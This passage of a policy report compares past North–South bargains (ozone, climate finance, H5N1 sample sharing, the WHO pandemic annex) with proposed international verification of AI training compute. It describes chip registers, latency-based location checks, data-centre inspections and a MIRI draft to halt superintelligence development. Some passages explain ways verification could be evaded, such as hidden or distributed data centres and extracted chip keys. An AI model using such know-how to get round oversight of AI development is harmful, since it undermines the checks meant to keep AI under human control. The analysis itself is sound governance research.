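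In May 2007 WHO's member states called for a vaccine stockpile and for talks on a fairer system. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, but the main dispute continued, and the talks took four years. *The 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (Kamradt-Scott and Lee 2011) recounts that by mid-2008 negotiators had excluded ordinary seasonal flu, which removed much of the market from the deal. Supari told her staff that she preferred deadlock to compromise. The first round of talks ended without agreement in May 2009. A new working group reached agreement in April 2011, after Indonesia had replaced Supari.

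WHO's members adopted the framework in May 2011. Companies that use the influenza network must together pay half its running costs. Those that receive samples also sign contracts to provide benefits, such as setting aside part of their pandemic vaccine production. Most other provisions, including those on technology transfer and lower prices for poor countries, are only recommendations about what governments and companies "should" do. Kamradt-Scott and Lee concluded that poorer countries had gained very little and that the framework left the vaccine market almost unchanged.

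Their verdict now looks too harsh about the funding. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports $350 million collected, 86 countries supported and more than 100 contracts signed. The contracts secure about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production. The doubts about vaccine supply remain, because that share is small for the countries that would depend on it and companies have not yet had to honour the contracts in an influenza pandemic.

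Indonesia also took a serious risk with the health of its own people and the rest of the world. Scientists needed recent samples to track changes in the virus, and a vaccine made without Indonesian strains might have worked poorly in Indonesia. A flu pandemic did begin in 2009, while the talks were deadlocked, but it came from a different virus, H1N1, first identified in North America, and most people who caught it recovered. If H5N1 had started to spread between people in 2007, the harm from Indonesia's refusal might have far outweighed the benefits the framework has since delivered.

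### The unfinished pandemic annex

The COVID-19 pandemic revived the argument on a larger scale. On 20 May 2025, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as the world's first. They left the hardest part, pathogen access and benefit-sharing, to an annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and receive vaccines, medicines and other benefits in return. Governments cannot sign the main agreement until they have adopted the annex, so disagreement over benefits is holding up the whole treaty.

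The annex was due in May 2026, but the member states gave themselves another year, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026). The main dispute is over when a company should become legally bound to share anything. In December 2025 more than 80 states, mostly African countries and a coalition that includes Brazil, China, India and Indonesia, proposed standard contracts that would bind users from the moment they get access. The European Union and other industrialised countries replied that blanket terms would slow early research, burden small firms and encourage scientists to work around the system.

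Negotiators were considering two designs by July 2026. The African states want countries of origin to keep control of samples and raw genetic data, with access through a network of national and regional institutions. The EU would link existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different kinds of access for different users. Both designs would give each sample a permanent identifier so investigators could trace later uses back to the country that supplied it.

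Talks in September ended without consensus, although delegates told the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, that there was some convergence (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After another round, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reported on 13 November that governments still aimed to finish by May 2027. So far the developing countries have won a mandate for binding contracts, but not the contracts themselves or any medicines.

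Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that withholding pathogens gives countries reliable leverage, because a company can often get the same virus from another country or from a laboratory that shares it freely. He would impose the duty to share benefits when governments authorise and buy the finished products, which would avoid having to prove whose sample a company used. But this would shift leverage to governments with large drug markets. Many of the countries asking for benefits have small markets, so they would depend on rich governments to enforce the duty against those governments' own manufacturers.

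### What separates the successes from the failures?

The four cases suggest several conditions for successful withholding.

| Case | Did others need the holdouts? | Was the benefit affordable and measurable? | Who controlled it? | Were the holdouts united? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, to prevent future growth in CFC use | Yes | Developing and developed countries equally | No, many had already joined |
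| Climate | Yes | Expensive, with disputed accounting | Mostly donors and development banks | Partly |
| Influenza | Yes, while H5N1 seemed an urgent threat | The cash was, but fair access to vaccines was harder to define | WHO, through contracts with companies | No, Vietnam kept sending samples |
| Pandemic annex | Depends on where an outbreak starts | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed | Largely, with over 80 states behind binding contracts |

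Withholding works best when others cannot get what they need elsewhere. In 2016, Brazil's laws on genetic resources delayed access to Zika virus samples. The virus then spread to Puerto Rico, where American government scientists could collect it without negotiating with Brazil, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*. But being needed is not enough, since climate finance arrived late even though nobody can limit global warming without China and India. Rich countries needed cooperation on both ozone and climate, but cooperation on ozone was much cheaper to buy.

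Modest, measurable demands are easier to meet and to check. The ozone fund paid for specific factories and chemicals, while Indonesia's broad demand for fair access produced a cash contribution and many nonbinding provisions. But even a modest, measurable demand can fail if the party making the promise needs someone else's consent to keep it. Egypt was promised a conference on a Middle East zone, which was set for 2012, would have cost very little and was easy to verify. It never took place because Israel had not agreed to attend.

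Equal control of the money reassured both sides in the ozone case, but it can't make donors pay. The Green Climate Fund also divides its board equally between developed and developing countries, yet most climate finance goes through other institutions, and the $100 billion still came late. The influenza framework has no equally divided board but has collected $350 million. Companies have a continuing reason to pay because they want the samples and information from WHO's network every year. The nuclear holdouts have nothing comparable to offer. If Brazil signed an Additional Protocol and disarmament stalled again, it would find it hard to withdraw its consent.

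Unity among the states holding out seems to matter least. Mexico, Nigeria, Venezuela, Brazil and Egypt all joined the Montreal Protocol before it had a fund, and Brazil and Egypt took seats on the fund's first executive committee. These early members got the same right to payment as China and India, whose refusal to join had done much to create that right. When Indonesia withheld H5N1 samples, other developing countries sympathized but gave little practical help. Vietnam was still sending samples in 2007, according to WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples*, and China sent some that June after a gap of almost a year. The pandemic annex has the broadest coalition of the four cases but has yet to deliver anything.

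The number of states holding out matters more when a rule needs everyone's agreement, but even then one well-placed government can be enough, as Brazil and Argentina showed in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

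## What would AI agreements ask of the Global South, and what is offered in return?

No international agreement yet requires any country to open its AI chips or data centres to inspectors. Researchers have drafted several that would. The strictest would require developing countries to get permission to train even a modest model in their own languages. For now, the main international restrictions on these countries are export controls, which the United States and China write without their involvement.

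Governments and the UN have offered developing countries training, a fund, and American or Chinese technology. So far the fund has a target but no agreed source of money, the American technology is for sale, and much of the Chinese offer is just beginning. None of these offers is formally made in exchange for accepting verification.

### How inspectors could check computing power

"Compute" is the AI field's word for computing power. Developers train a model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and they count the total work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single sums on decimal numbers. A common approximation is:

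training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Training a small model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

Arms control specialists are interested in compute for much the same reason they are interested in enriched uranium. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but large-scale training needs scarce equipment. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Proposals for verifying compute combine four kinds of check.

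A chip register would record every advanced chip from the factory onwards, with its serial number, owner, site and any resale. Inspectors could then do a sum like the one the IAEA does for uranium:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips destroyed − chips found at registered sites

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips in this way because rogue data centres are hard to find. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, for example, fit in two servers and draw roughly 20 kilowatts, far too little to stand out in a satellite image. Companies have already sold millions of chips without a register, which is the weakness of this approach.

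Location checks would show whether a registered chip is still roughly where its owner says. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer unless someone has extracted the chip's secret key and is answering from another machine. The check also doesn't show what the chip is doing.

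Data-centre inspectors would count chips, examine cables and power supplies, and look for hidden rooms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, also suggests using satellite images and suppliers' records to find undeclared sites. It recommends checking for implausible accounts of how compute was used, such as a major AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. Developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites, which makes hidden work harder to find by looking for large buildings, but whistleblowers and chip registers could still help.

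The last check is a report on each large training run, stating how many chips the developer used, for how long and for what. Inspectors could compare the reports with how much computation the chips could have performed. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, so 1,000 of them could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. If the reports accounted for only half of that capacity, the operator would have to explain the rest. The European Union already requires companies to notify it of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but those reports go to a domestic regulator, not to foreign inspectors.

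All four checks could expose secrets, the concern Brazil raised at Resende, where it hid its centrifuges behind panels. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, says an ideal scheme would show one country that another is following the rules while keeping both countries' most important secrets safe. The RAND paper describes six largely independent ways to try this. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. But engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the technical parts.

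Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares the IAEA's methods one by one with possible AI equivalents. At least one of the IAEA's most useful tools, environmental sampling, would be hard to reproduce for AI, because a finished computation leaves no particles to collect. AI inspectors would therefore depend more on continuous monitoring, which is more intrusive than occasional visits.

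### What the proposals would require

The most demanding draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China that would eventually cover every country.

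The proposed agreement would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect many universities and medium-sized companies. The limit is so low because, at the speeds given above, sixteen chips would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. The agreement would also restrict research that could make AI more capable or make verification harder.

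These duties would fall very differently on countries with and without data centres.

| Duty in the MIRI draft | Country with very few AI chips | Country with AI data centres but no frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Locate and report existing chips | A small search, but it needs staff and a law | A register of thousands of chips and their owners |
| Put larger groups of chips under monitoring | Almost no effect until it buys more | Inspectors in commercial, university and perhaps government sites |
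| Get approval for runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Applies if it begins training models | Applies to many national-language models |
| Carry out no runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Gives up a future option | Gives up plans it may already have |
| Restrict some AI research | New limits on its scientists | New limits on its scientists and companies |
| Control exports of chips | Mostly a matter of stopping smuggling in transit | Checks on resale and on foreign customers |

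The small model described earlier would need about eight times as much compute as the approval threshold. A ministry in Indonesia or Nigeria would therefore need approval from the coalition's authorities to train such a model for local languages, even though it would be far behind the best American and Chinese ones. The ministry could not train a model at the level of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese system released in early 2025 that took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up some beneficial uses of AI, but they would let everyone keep using existing systems.

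The draft is in one respect more equal than the NPT, which let five states keep their weapons, because the halt would also apply to American and Chinese developers. Its decision-making is less equal, since the United States and China would be the first members of the executive council that governs the agreement. The drafters expect the council to add states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". They want to limit how many parties must consent to changes so that the rules can adapt quickly. That is sensible when technology moves this fast, but most developing countries would live under thresholds that two governments could change.

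Scher and colleagues suggest encouraging other countries to join by offering security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions if these incentives are not enough. MIRI has argued that the agreement could work without every country, as long as the coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. If that is right, the coalition would have less reason to offer reluctant countries incentives to join, although it would still want their help in finding smuggled chips.

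Other proposals would require much less of most countries. The RAND paper deals with confidential oversight of AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips, a threshold that would exclude nearly every university and many countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty requiring developers above a compute threshold to submit to audits of their models, information security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A country with no such developer would have almost nothing to do. It might also have little say, since Kenya was the only African member when governments launched a network of safety institutes in November 2024.

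*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from an Oxford group, analyses several possible agreements and how states could verify each one, without arguing for a single treaty. It deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. For a developing country, the choice among agreements matters more than the choice of inspection method, because under a limit of thousands of chips it would mainly observe checks on other countries, while a limit of sixteen would bring inspectors to its own universities.

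The United States and China, which would have to lead the MIRI agreement, have so far taken only small steps toward it. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026), but neither is a system of inspections.

### The American export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published a much wider "AI diffusion" rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could buy almost nothing. Most of the rest, including Brazil, India and Indonesia, faced a national cap of about 50,000 high-end chips over three years, though buyers could exceed it by meeting security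 conditions. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

The government then dealt with buyers more individually. In November 2025 it authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. This was a small example of access in return for oversight, although both buyers were rich and paid for the chips themselves. In January 2026 the government began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case instead of refusing them by default.

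The United States reimposed country-wide restrictions on AI chip exports on 16 November 2026. Exporters now need licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of the chips being diverted elsewhere. Companies with pending or continuing sales have 90 days to obtain a licence.

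The same rule is meant to stop companies from embargoed countries training advanced models on American chips in third-party data centres abroad. Data centres have to investigate who their customers are and who directly or indirectly owns those customers. It is the closest thing now in force to compute verification in developing countries. But the United States wrote it alone, without prior public comment, and can change it without other countries' consent.

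Brazil has a veto over new rules on nuclear trade through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but no equivalent power over chip licences. The five countries can't satisfy the rule by signing an agreement, because Washington bases the requirement on its own assessment of smuggling. A chip register with reliable location checks might give them a way to answer that concern. Verification would still be a burden, but it could help a country already facing licences obtain chips if Washington agreed in advance to relax them in return.

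### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, such as systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the full draft also covers biomedicine and solar power, and adds 14 technologies to the list of prohibited exports and 26 to the restricted list. The prohibited items include the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence.

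Under the draft, foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but they might need a Chinese export licence to put a model containing restricted technology on servers in their own country. AsiaOne notes that this could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more oversight of transfers. But a foreign government can lose access more easily to a model on someone else's servers than to one on its own.

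The open-source exemption would soften the controls considerably. Technology already published in open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, so a university in Ethiopia that has downloaded an open Chinese model could keep using and adapting it. The exemption is narrower for future exports. Open-source technology that falls under the controls would get simplified licensing, but Beijing could still refuse a license.

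Public comments closed on 15 November. Until final rules take effect, exporters have to register certain transfers of the listed technologies. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If they restrict access further, the exemption will protect access to a growing stock of older models but not to the newest.

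### What governments and the UN have promised

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI and development in 2024. The first, led by the United States and adopted in March, called for help to close the digital divide. The second, led by China and adopted in July, focused on building developing countries' capacity. Both passed by consensus, but neither is binding or provides funding.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a global fund to pay for basic AI capacity in developing countries, covering skills, data and affordable computing power. At the February 2026 summit in India, he was still calling for its creation, with a target of $3 billion. African governments had proposed a $60 billion fund for Africa alone in April 2025, so even if the UN fund met its target, it would be small compared with what recipients say they need.

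The UN has done better at creating places to talk. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all governments and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess evidence about AI's risks and opportunities. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. It scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. These bodies offer every state a voice and the same scientific advice, which many developing countries have lacked, but they have no computing power to distribute.

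India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first of the global AI summits to take place in a developing country. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, which included a voluntary charter on spreading access to basic AI resources. The charter commits no government to an amount or a date. Indian companies also announced very large data centre investments at about the time of the summit, but these were commercial investments in India rather than aid to poorer countries.

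China has been building its own institution. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). People's Daily's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists broad aims, including international cooperation and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports. Three days later, according to Xinhua, the foreign ministry said that 38 countries had become founding members, that China was the first to ratify, and that work to get the organisation running was continuing.

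In a speech on 17 July, which Xinhua published as *Full text* (2026), President Xi Jinping promised that over five years China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, and help 30 countries use an AI weather-warning system. He said China would also develop AI centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League. The training has started. Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure Al delivers sustainable value* (2026) describes a six-day workshop at Peking University in September with participants from 37 countries.

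The United States is offering technology for sale. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of American AI packages that combine chips, models, security and applications, and to help arrange government finance for them. By July 2026 the department had received 78 applications, three times as many as it had expected, according to the Indian news agency IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also worried that they had too few staff to handle the work. Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) reports that the department chose the first 33 packages in November, and that companies could apply from the 30th to use them for specific foreign deals.

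| Promise | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolutions on AI capacity | March and July 2024 | Adopted, but with no money attached |
| UN fund for AI, with a $3 billion target | Still a proposal in February 2026 | No evidence of money paid out |
| UN Scientific Panel | August 2025 | 40 members appointed in February 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | August 2025 | First two meetings set for 2026 and 2027 |
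| New Delhi charter on access to AI | February 2026 | Voluntary, with no amount or deadline |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | 38 founding members, still being set up |
| 5,000 Chinese training places | July 2026 | Under way, with until 2031 to finish |
| American AI export packages | July 2025 | 33 packages chosen, applications for deals just opening |

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the American programme could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. They want the government to use it as a tool of foreign policy. This also matters to buyers, because a country gains nothing new from the programme if it would have made the same purchase without it.

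Washington announced its new chip licences and its first export packages within about a day of each other. A company selling a package with advanced chips to Brazil or Indonesia will probably need a licence as well. Both countries helped found the Chinese-led organisation in July. Lutnick said the licences were meant to prevent diversion, and there is no evidence that membership influenced him, but Beijing can now easily argue that American technology comes with conditions.

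China's promises are hard to reconcile with some of the verification proposals. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026* (2026), Guo said that every country has a right to "the foundational capabilities for independent AI development". This is close to the "inalienable right" to nuclear energy in Article IV of the NPT, and could lead to the same argument over what the right covers. A government could say the right includes training a large national model, while a coalition enforcing MIRI's thresholds would say it stops at 10²⁴ FLOP.

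### How to measure a benefit

Donors and recipients can disagree widely about how much money has been provided, as they did over climate finance, even though money seems the easiest benefit to count. A useful agreement would count only money that had arrived, report grants separately from loans and private investment, and exclude existing aid that donors had relabelled. The UN fund's $3 billion is a target, so none of it would count until it was paid in.

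Access to computing power is best measured by how many chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) local researchers and companies actually used, at what price and on which chips. A data centre in Nairobi that rents all its capacity to foreign firms gives Kenyan users very little. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100 chip, the whole UN fund could buy about 96,000 chips. Split evenly among the 134 members of the G77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, that is about 700 each, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff.

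A cluster of 700 chips would be valuable to a country that has none, but in about six weeks it could also complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold at which MIRI's draft prohibits training. Under that draft, a country with almost nothing to inspect would need permanent monitoring once it was given computing power. The ozone fund, by contrast, reduced the amount of inspection needed with each factory it converted.

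Model access can range from a government discount on an American company's chatbot to the full weights of a model, the file of numbers that lets anyone run it. A supplier can quickly withdraw a chatbot, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The best measures of access are how many months the model is behind the leading ones, how well it works in local languages, what it costs, and whether users can run it on their own machines.

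Training is cheap, and donors can easily count the participants. China's 5,000 places work out to between seven and eight people a year per G77 member. A short seminar may be useful to an official who has to write a country's first AI rules, but attendance figures don't show whether anyone learned enough to build or inspect a system. Donors could instead report how many participants were doing AI work in their own country two years later. If the training included inspectors, it would also help poorer states carry out an agreement, much as American and Japanese programmes have helped small states apply the Additional Protocol.

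A developing country that wants security will also care about what a supplier can take back. If it accepts inspections in return for cloud access, the supplier can later end the service, but the inspectors keep what they have learned. Chips on the country's own soil and downloadable weights would be safer for it, but those are also the benefits that make an agreement to limit dangerous AI hardest to verify.

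## Would Global South states refuse AI verification until benefits arrive?

Most Global South states probably would not refuse AI verification while waiting for benefits. A few that host large data centres could make their acceptance depend on chips or money, and many others would ask for help before applying new rules. This is a forecast, because no treaty yet requires compute verification. The evidence is indirect and comes from what governments have said about AI rules in general and how they responded to nuclear inspections.

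### What governments have said so far

Governments set out their positions most fully at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Developing countries mostly asked for benefits. Some objected to restrictions, and Indonesia came closest to stating a condition.

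The G77 accepts the usual safety principles, such as transparency, accountability and human oversight. But its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered in Geneva, says that these principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that all countries can apply them. The group asked for finance, technology transfer and help building universities and regulators. It did not say what its members would do if the support never came.

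Individual ministers were blunter. Pakistan's minister called inclusion without investment "an empty promise". Malawi's complained, "We lack the scale, yet we are expected to meet the same high standards," according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript. Kenya's minister asked for affordable computing power and fair financing.

Global South states would want very different things in return for accepting inspectors. The UAE aligned itself with the G77 on AI in June (UAE Mission to the UN, 2026), but it can pay for its own data centres, whereas Malawi is short of reliable electricity.

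The objections to restrictions are mainly about sovereignty and trade. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance. They declared that all countries have the right to "benefit from, develop, and use AI" and called for easier access to "critical components", which presumably include chips. They also warned against using technical standards to keep developing economies out of the market. They favoured auditing AI systems, for bias among other things, but did not mention inspecting chips or data centres. The statement covered only non-military AI.

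Zambia made similar points in Geneva for a group of states that cooperate on AI training and infrastructure. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, it claimed an equal right for all countries to design and use AI, and urged governments to refrain from unilateral economic measures that break international law. In its April *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), the G77 had asked for the dialogue to cover how "unilateral coercive measures" affect developing countries' ability to build AI. Diplomats usually use that phrase for sanctions, but it could easily also cover chip controls.

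India's objection could matter more for verification. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, its UN ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), said that the UN's scientific panel on AI should not focus only on risks and should avoid "policy prescription". Negotiators of a verification treaty would have to choose a compute threshold, and the panel is the most obvious neutral body to advise them. If the panel followed India's position, it could describe the dangers of large training runs but not recommend a limit.

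Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, ended her speech in Geneva with the principle "capacity before compliance". This could be a condition for accepting rules, or it could mean only that a country can't apply rules without the staff to do so. She did not say which rules she meant or how much capacity would be enough. India's delegate likewise said that the world must "first close the glaring capacity gaps" before the Global South can take a meaningful part in AI governance, which is a claim about what countries are able to do rather than a threat to withhold consent. Brazil was more explicit than either in 2008, when it refused to accept new nuclear obligations until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament.

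Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, suggested a milder version, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, with common definitions and testing methods that each country could introduce as its institutions became ready. This resembles the ozone agreement, under which developing countries accepted the duty at once but had ten extra years to carry it out.

Egypt and South Africa belong to both the G77 and BRICS, so they have at least formally endorsed the joint positions. There is no sign that Egypt, which ties arms control agreements to Israel, has done the same with AI. African governments also made capacity their priority in Kigali in 2025, when 49 countries and the African Union adopted a declaration on AI.

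BRICS is a poor guide to what any one member would do. *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2026) recounts that the foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement in May 2026 because of the war in Iran. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the leaders did adopt a declaration in September, which called AI an immense opportunity for growth. Members can agree on that far more easily than on when to admit inspectors.

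### Why some might refuse

Governments can easily justify rejecting rules they did not help to write. Bogantes told the Geneva meeting that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. The South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, insists in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that "a handful of large economies alone" cannot decide how to govern AI. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said in New Delhi in February that he wants the UN to lead instead (ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* (2026)). An agreement drafted in Washington and Beijing would offend all of them, whatever its terms.

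Some developing countries take part in the G7's discussions of AI, but as guests they can't block a G7 text. France included India, Kenya, Brazil and Egypt in 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

The new American chip licences give some governments a more recent grievance than the NPT. In Geneva, Thailand's digital minister offered the country to the UN as a "sandbox", or supervised testing ground, for AI governance. Singapore's minister described his country's work with safety researchers. Both countries still came under the American licences in November. So did Malaysia, which had required permits since July 2025 for re-exporting American AI chips. Other governments may well conclude that cooperating does not secure access to chips, even though a testing ground for AI rules would do little to prevent the smuggling that worries Washington.

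Memories of the nuclear dispute could make this resentment worse. Brazilian and Egyptian diplomats have spent years explaining why a voluntary measure must stay voluntary. They have had little need for these arguments on AI, partly because communications and technology ministers have done most of the talking. But foreign ministries would probably handle the negotiations for a verification treaty, and their officials remember what non-nuclear states gave up in 1995 and how little they got in return.

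A country's nuclear record may be a poor guide to its position on AI. Indonesia accepted the Additional Protocol early, yet it has come closest to setting a condition on AI rules. The complaint about AI also differs from the one about disarmament. In Geneva, Libya's representative warned against repeating "the errors of the past when we left half of humanity outside of technology". That concern is closer to Article IV of the NPT, which promises access to civilian technology, than to Article VI, which promises disarmament. Rich countries could meet a demand for access much more easily than a demand to disarm.

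### Why most would probably accept

Most developing countries accepted the stricter nuclear inspections even though disarmament had stalled, because they found the burden tolerable and wanted to reassure their neighbours.

Compute verification would be an even smaller burden for most of them, because they would have few chips to register and few buildings to open to inspectors. According to Bogantes, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has another 15 percent. Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and everyone else share the remaining 10 percent. Uganda's minister put Africa's share of the world's AI compute at less than 1 percent.

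Many governments also want chips and investment. Accepting inspections could help them get American export licences, and refusing would make that harder. Brazil could refuse nuclear inspections partly because it had built its own centrifuges, but no developing country other than China can produce advanced AI chips in quantity. Chip exporters could therefore make verification a condition of sale without negotiating a treaty.

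Some developing countries want stronger international rules than the great powers do. Eswatini's prime minister told the Geneva meeting that voluntary principles were not enough and that "we need rules that can be audited". Mali asked for clear international rules that respect developing countries' rights. Bahrain said it was leading exploratory work towards a study for a global AI treaty. These governments could have objected to binding rules but asked for them instead, although they were not discussing data-centre inspections.

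The American delegate, by contrast, called voluntary cooperation between government and industry "the only AI security approach agile enough" to meet new challenges. The United States endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration in February, but the text included no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). For now, American reluctance is a bigger obstacle to a verification treaty than any condition set by the Global South.

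Whether states refused would also depend on what the inspectors were enforcing. Almost no developing country would have reason to refuse if the agreement covered only companies training the most powerful models. But India, Brazil and Indonesia would probably resist limits as strict as those in MIRI's draft, which would cover fairly small national-language models. Their main objection would be to the limits themselves, so offers of computing power or training places might not change their minds.

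### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Rich countries can deliver AI benefits to one country at a time and in small amounts. If a hundred chips arrive in Nairobi, Kenyans can use them the same day, whatever happens in Brazil. Disarmament can also happen in stages, as it did under New START, but Brazil gains almost nothing it can use when Russia retires a hundred warheads, and it can't receive a separate share of disarmament in return for its signature. Countries could therefore negotiate separately over AI, which would make refusal more effective for a country with something to trade and less effective for a united bloc.

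States that held out over AI would also be doing so at an earlier stage of the bargain. Egypt and Brazil had already joined the NPT and accepted comprehensive safeguards when the IAEA asked them for more, so they could offer only a further step. No state has yet made an equivalent promise about AI. A government that declined an AI verification treaty could still offer to join it, as China and India could with the ozone treaty before its fund existed.

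Some AI benefits arrive without any bargain. At the Geneva meeting, Aziz Abakirov of Kyrgyzstan's High Technology Park described a speech model that supports more than 15 languages, including Kyrgyz and Arabic. His team trained it in six hours on eight chips and gave away the training code. Even if all eight were H100s, the computation would have been:

8 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 21,600 seconds ≈ 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

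That is less than a hundredth of the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval. A country that can build useful tools with so little computing power, or download a Chinese model and adapt it, has less reason to accept inspectors in return for promised access. But it would still need chips to run a downloaded model, and a strict agreement might stop developers from releasing the strongest ones.

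China is a rival supplier of AI, much as Russia is in the nuclear trade. Egypt, which is getting Russian reactors without a protocol, might hope to get AI from China without American conditions. In Geneva, China's industry minister presented his country's open models as a cheaper way for other countries to adopt AI. But China has much less computing power than the United States and needs chips for its own companies.

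This rivalry would help holdouts most against a scheme led only by the United States and its allies. The strictest global proposals could take effect only if the United States and China acted together, and a country that refused would then have nowhere else to buy large numbers of advanced chips.

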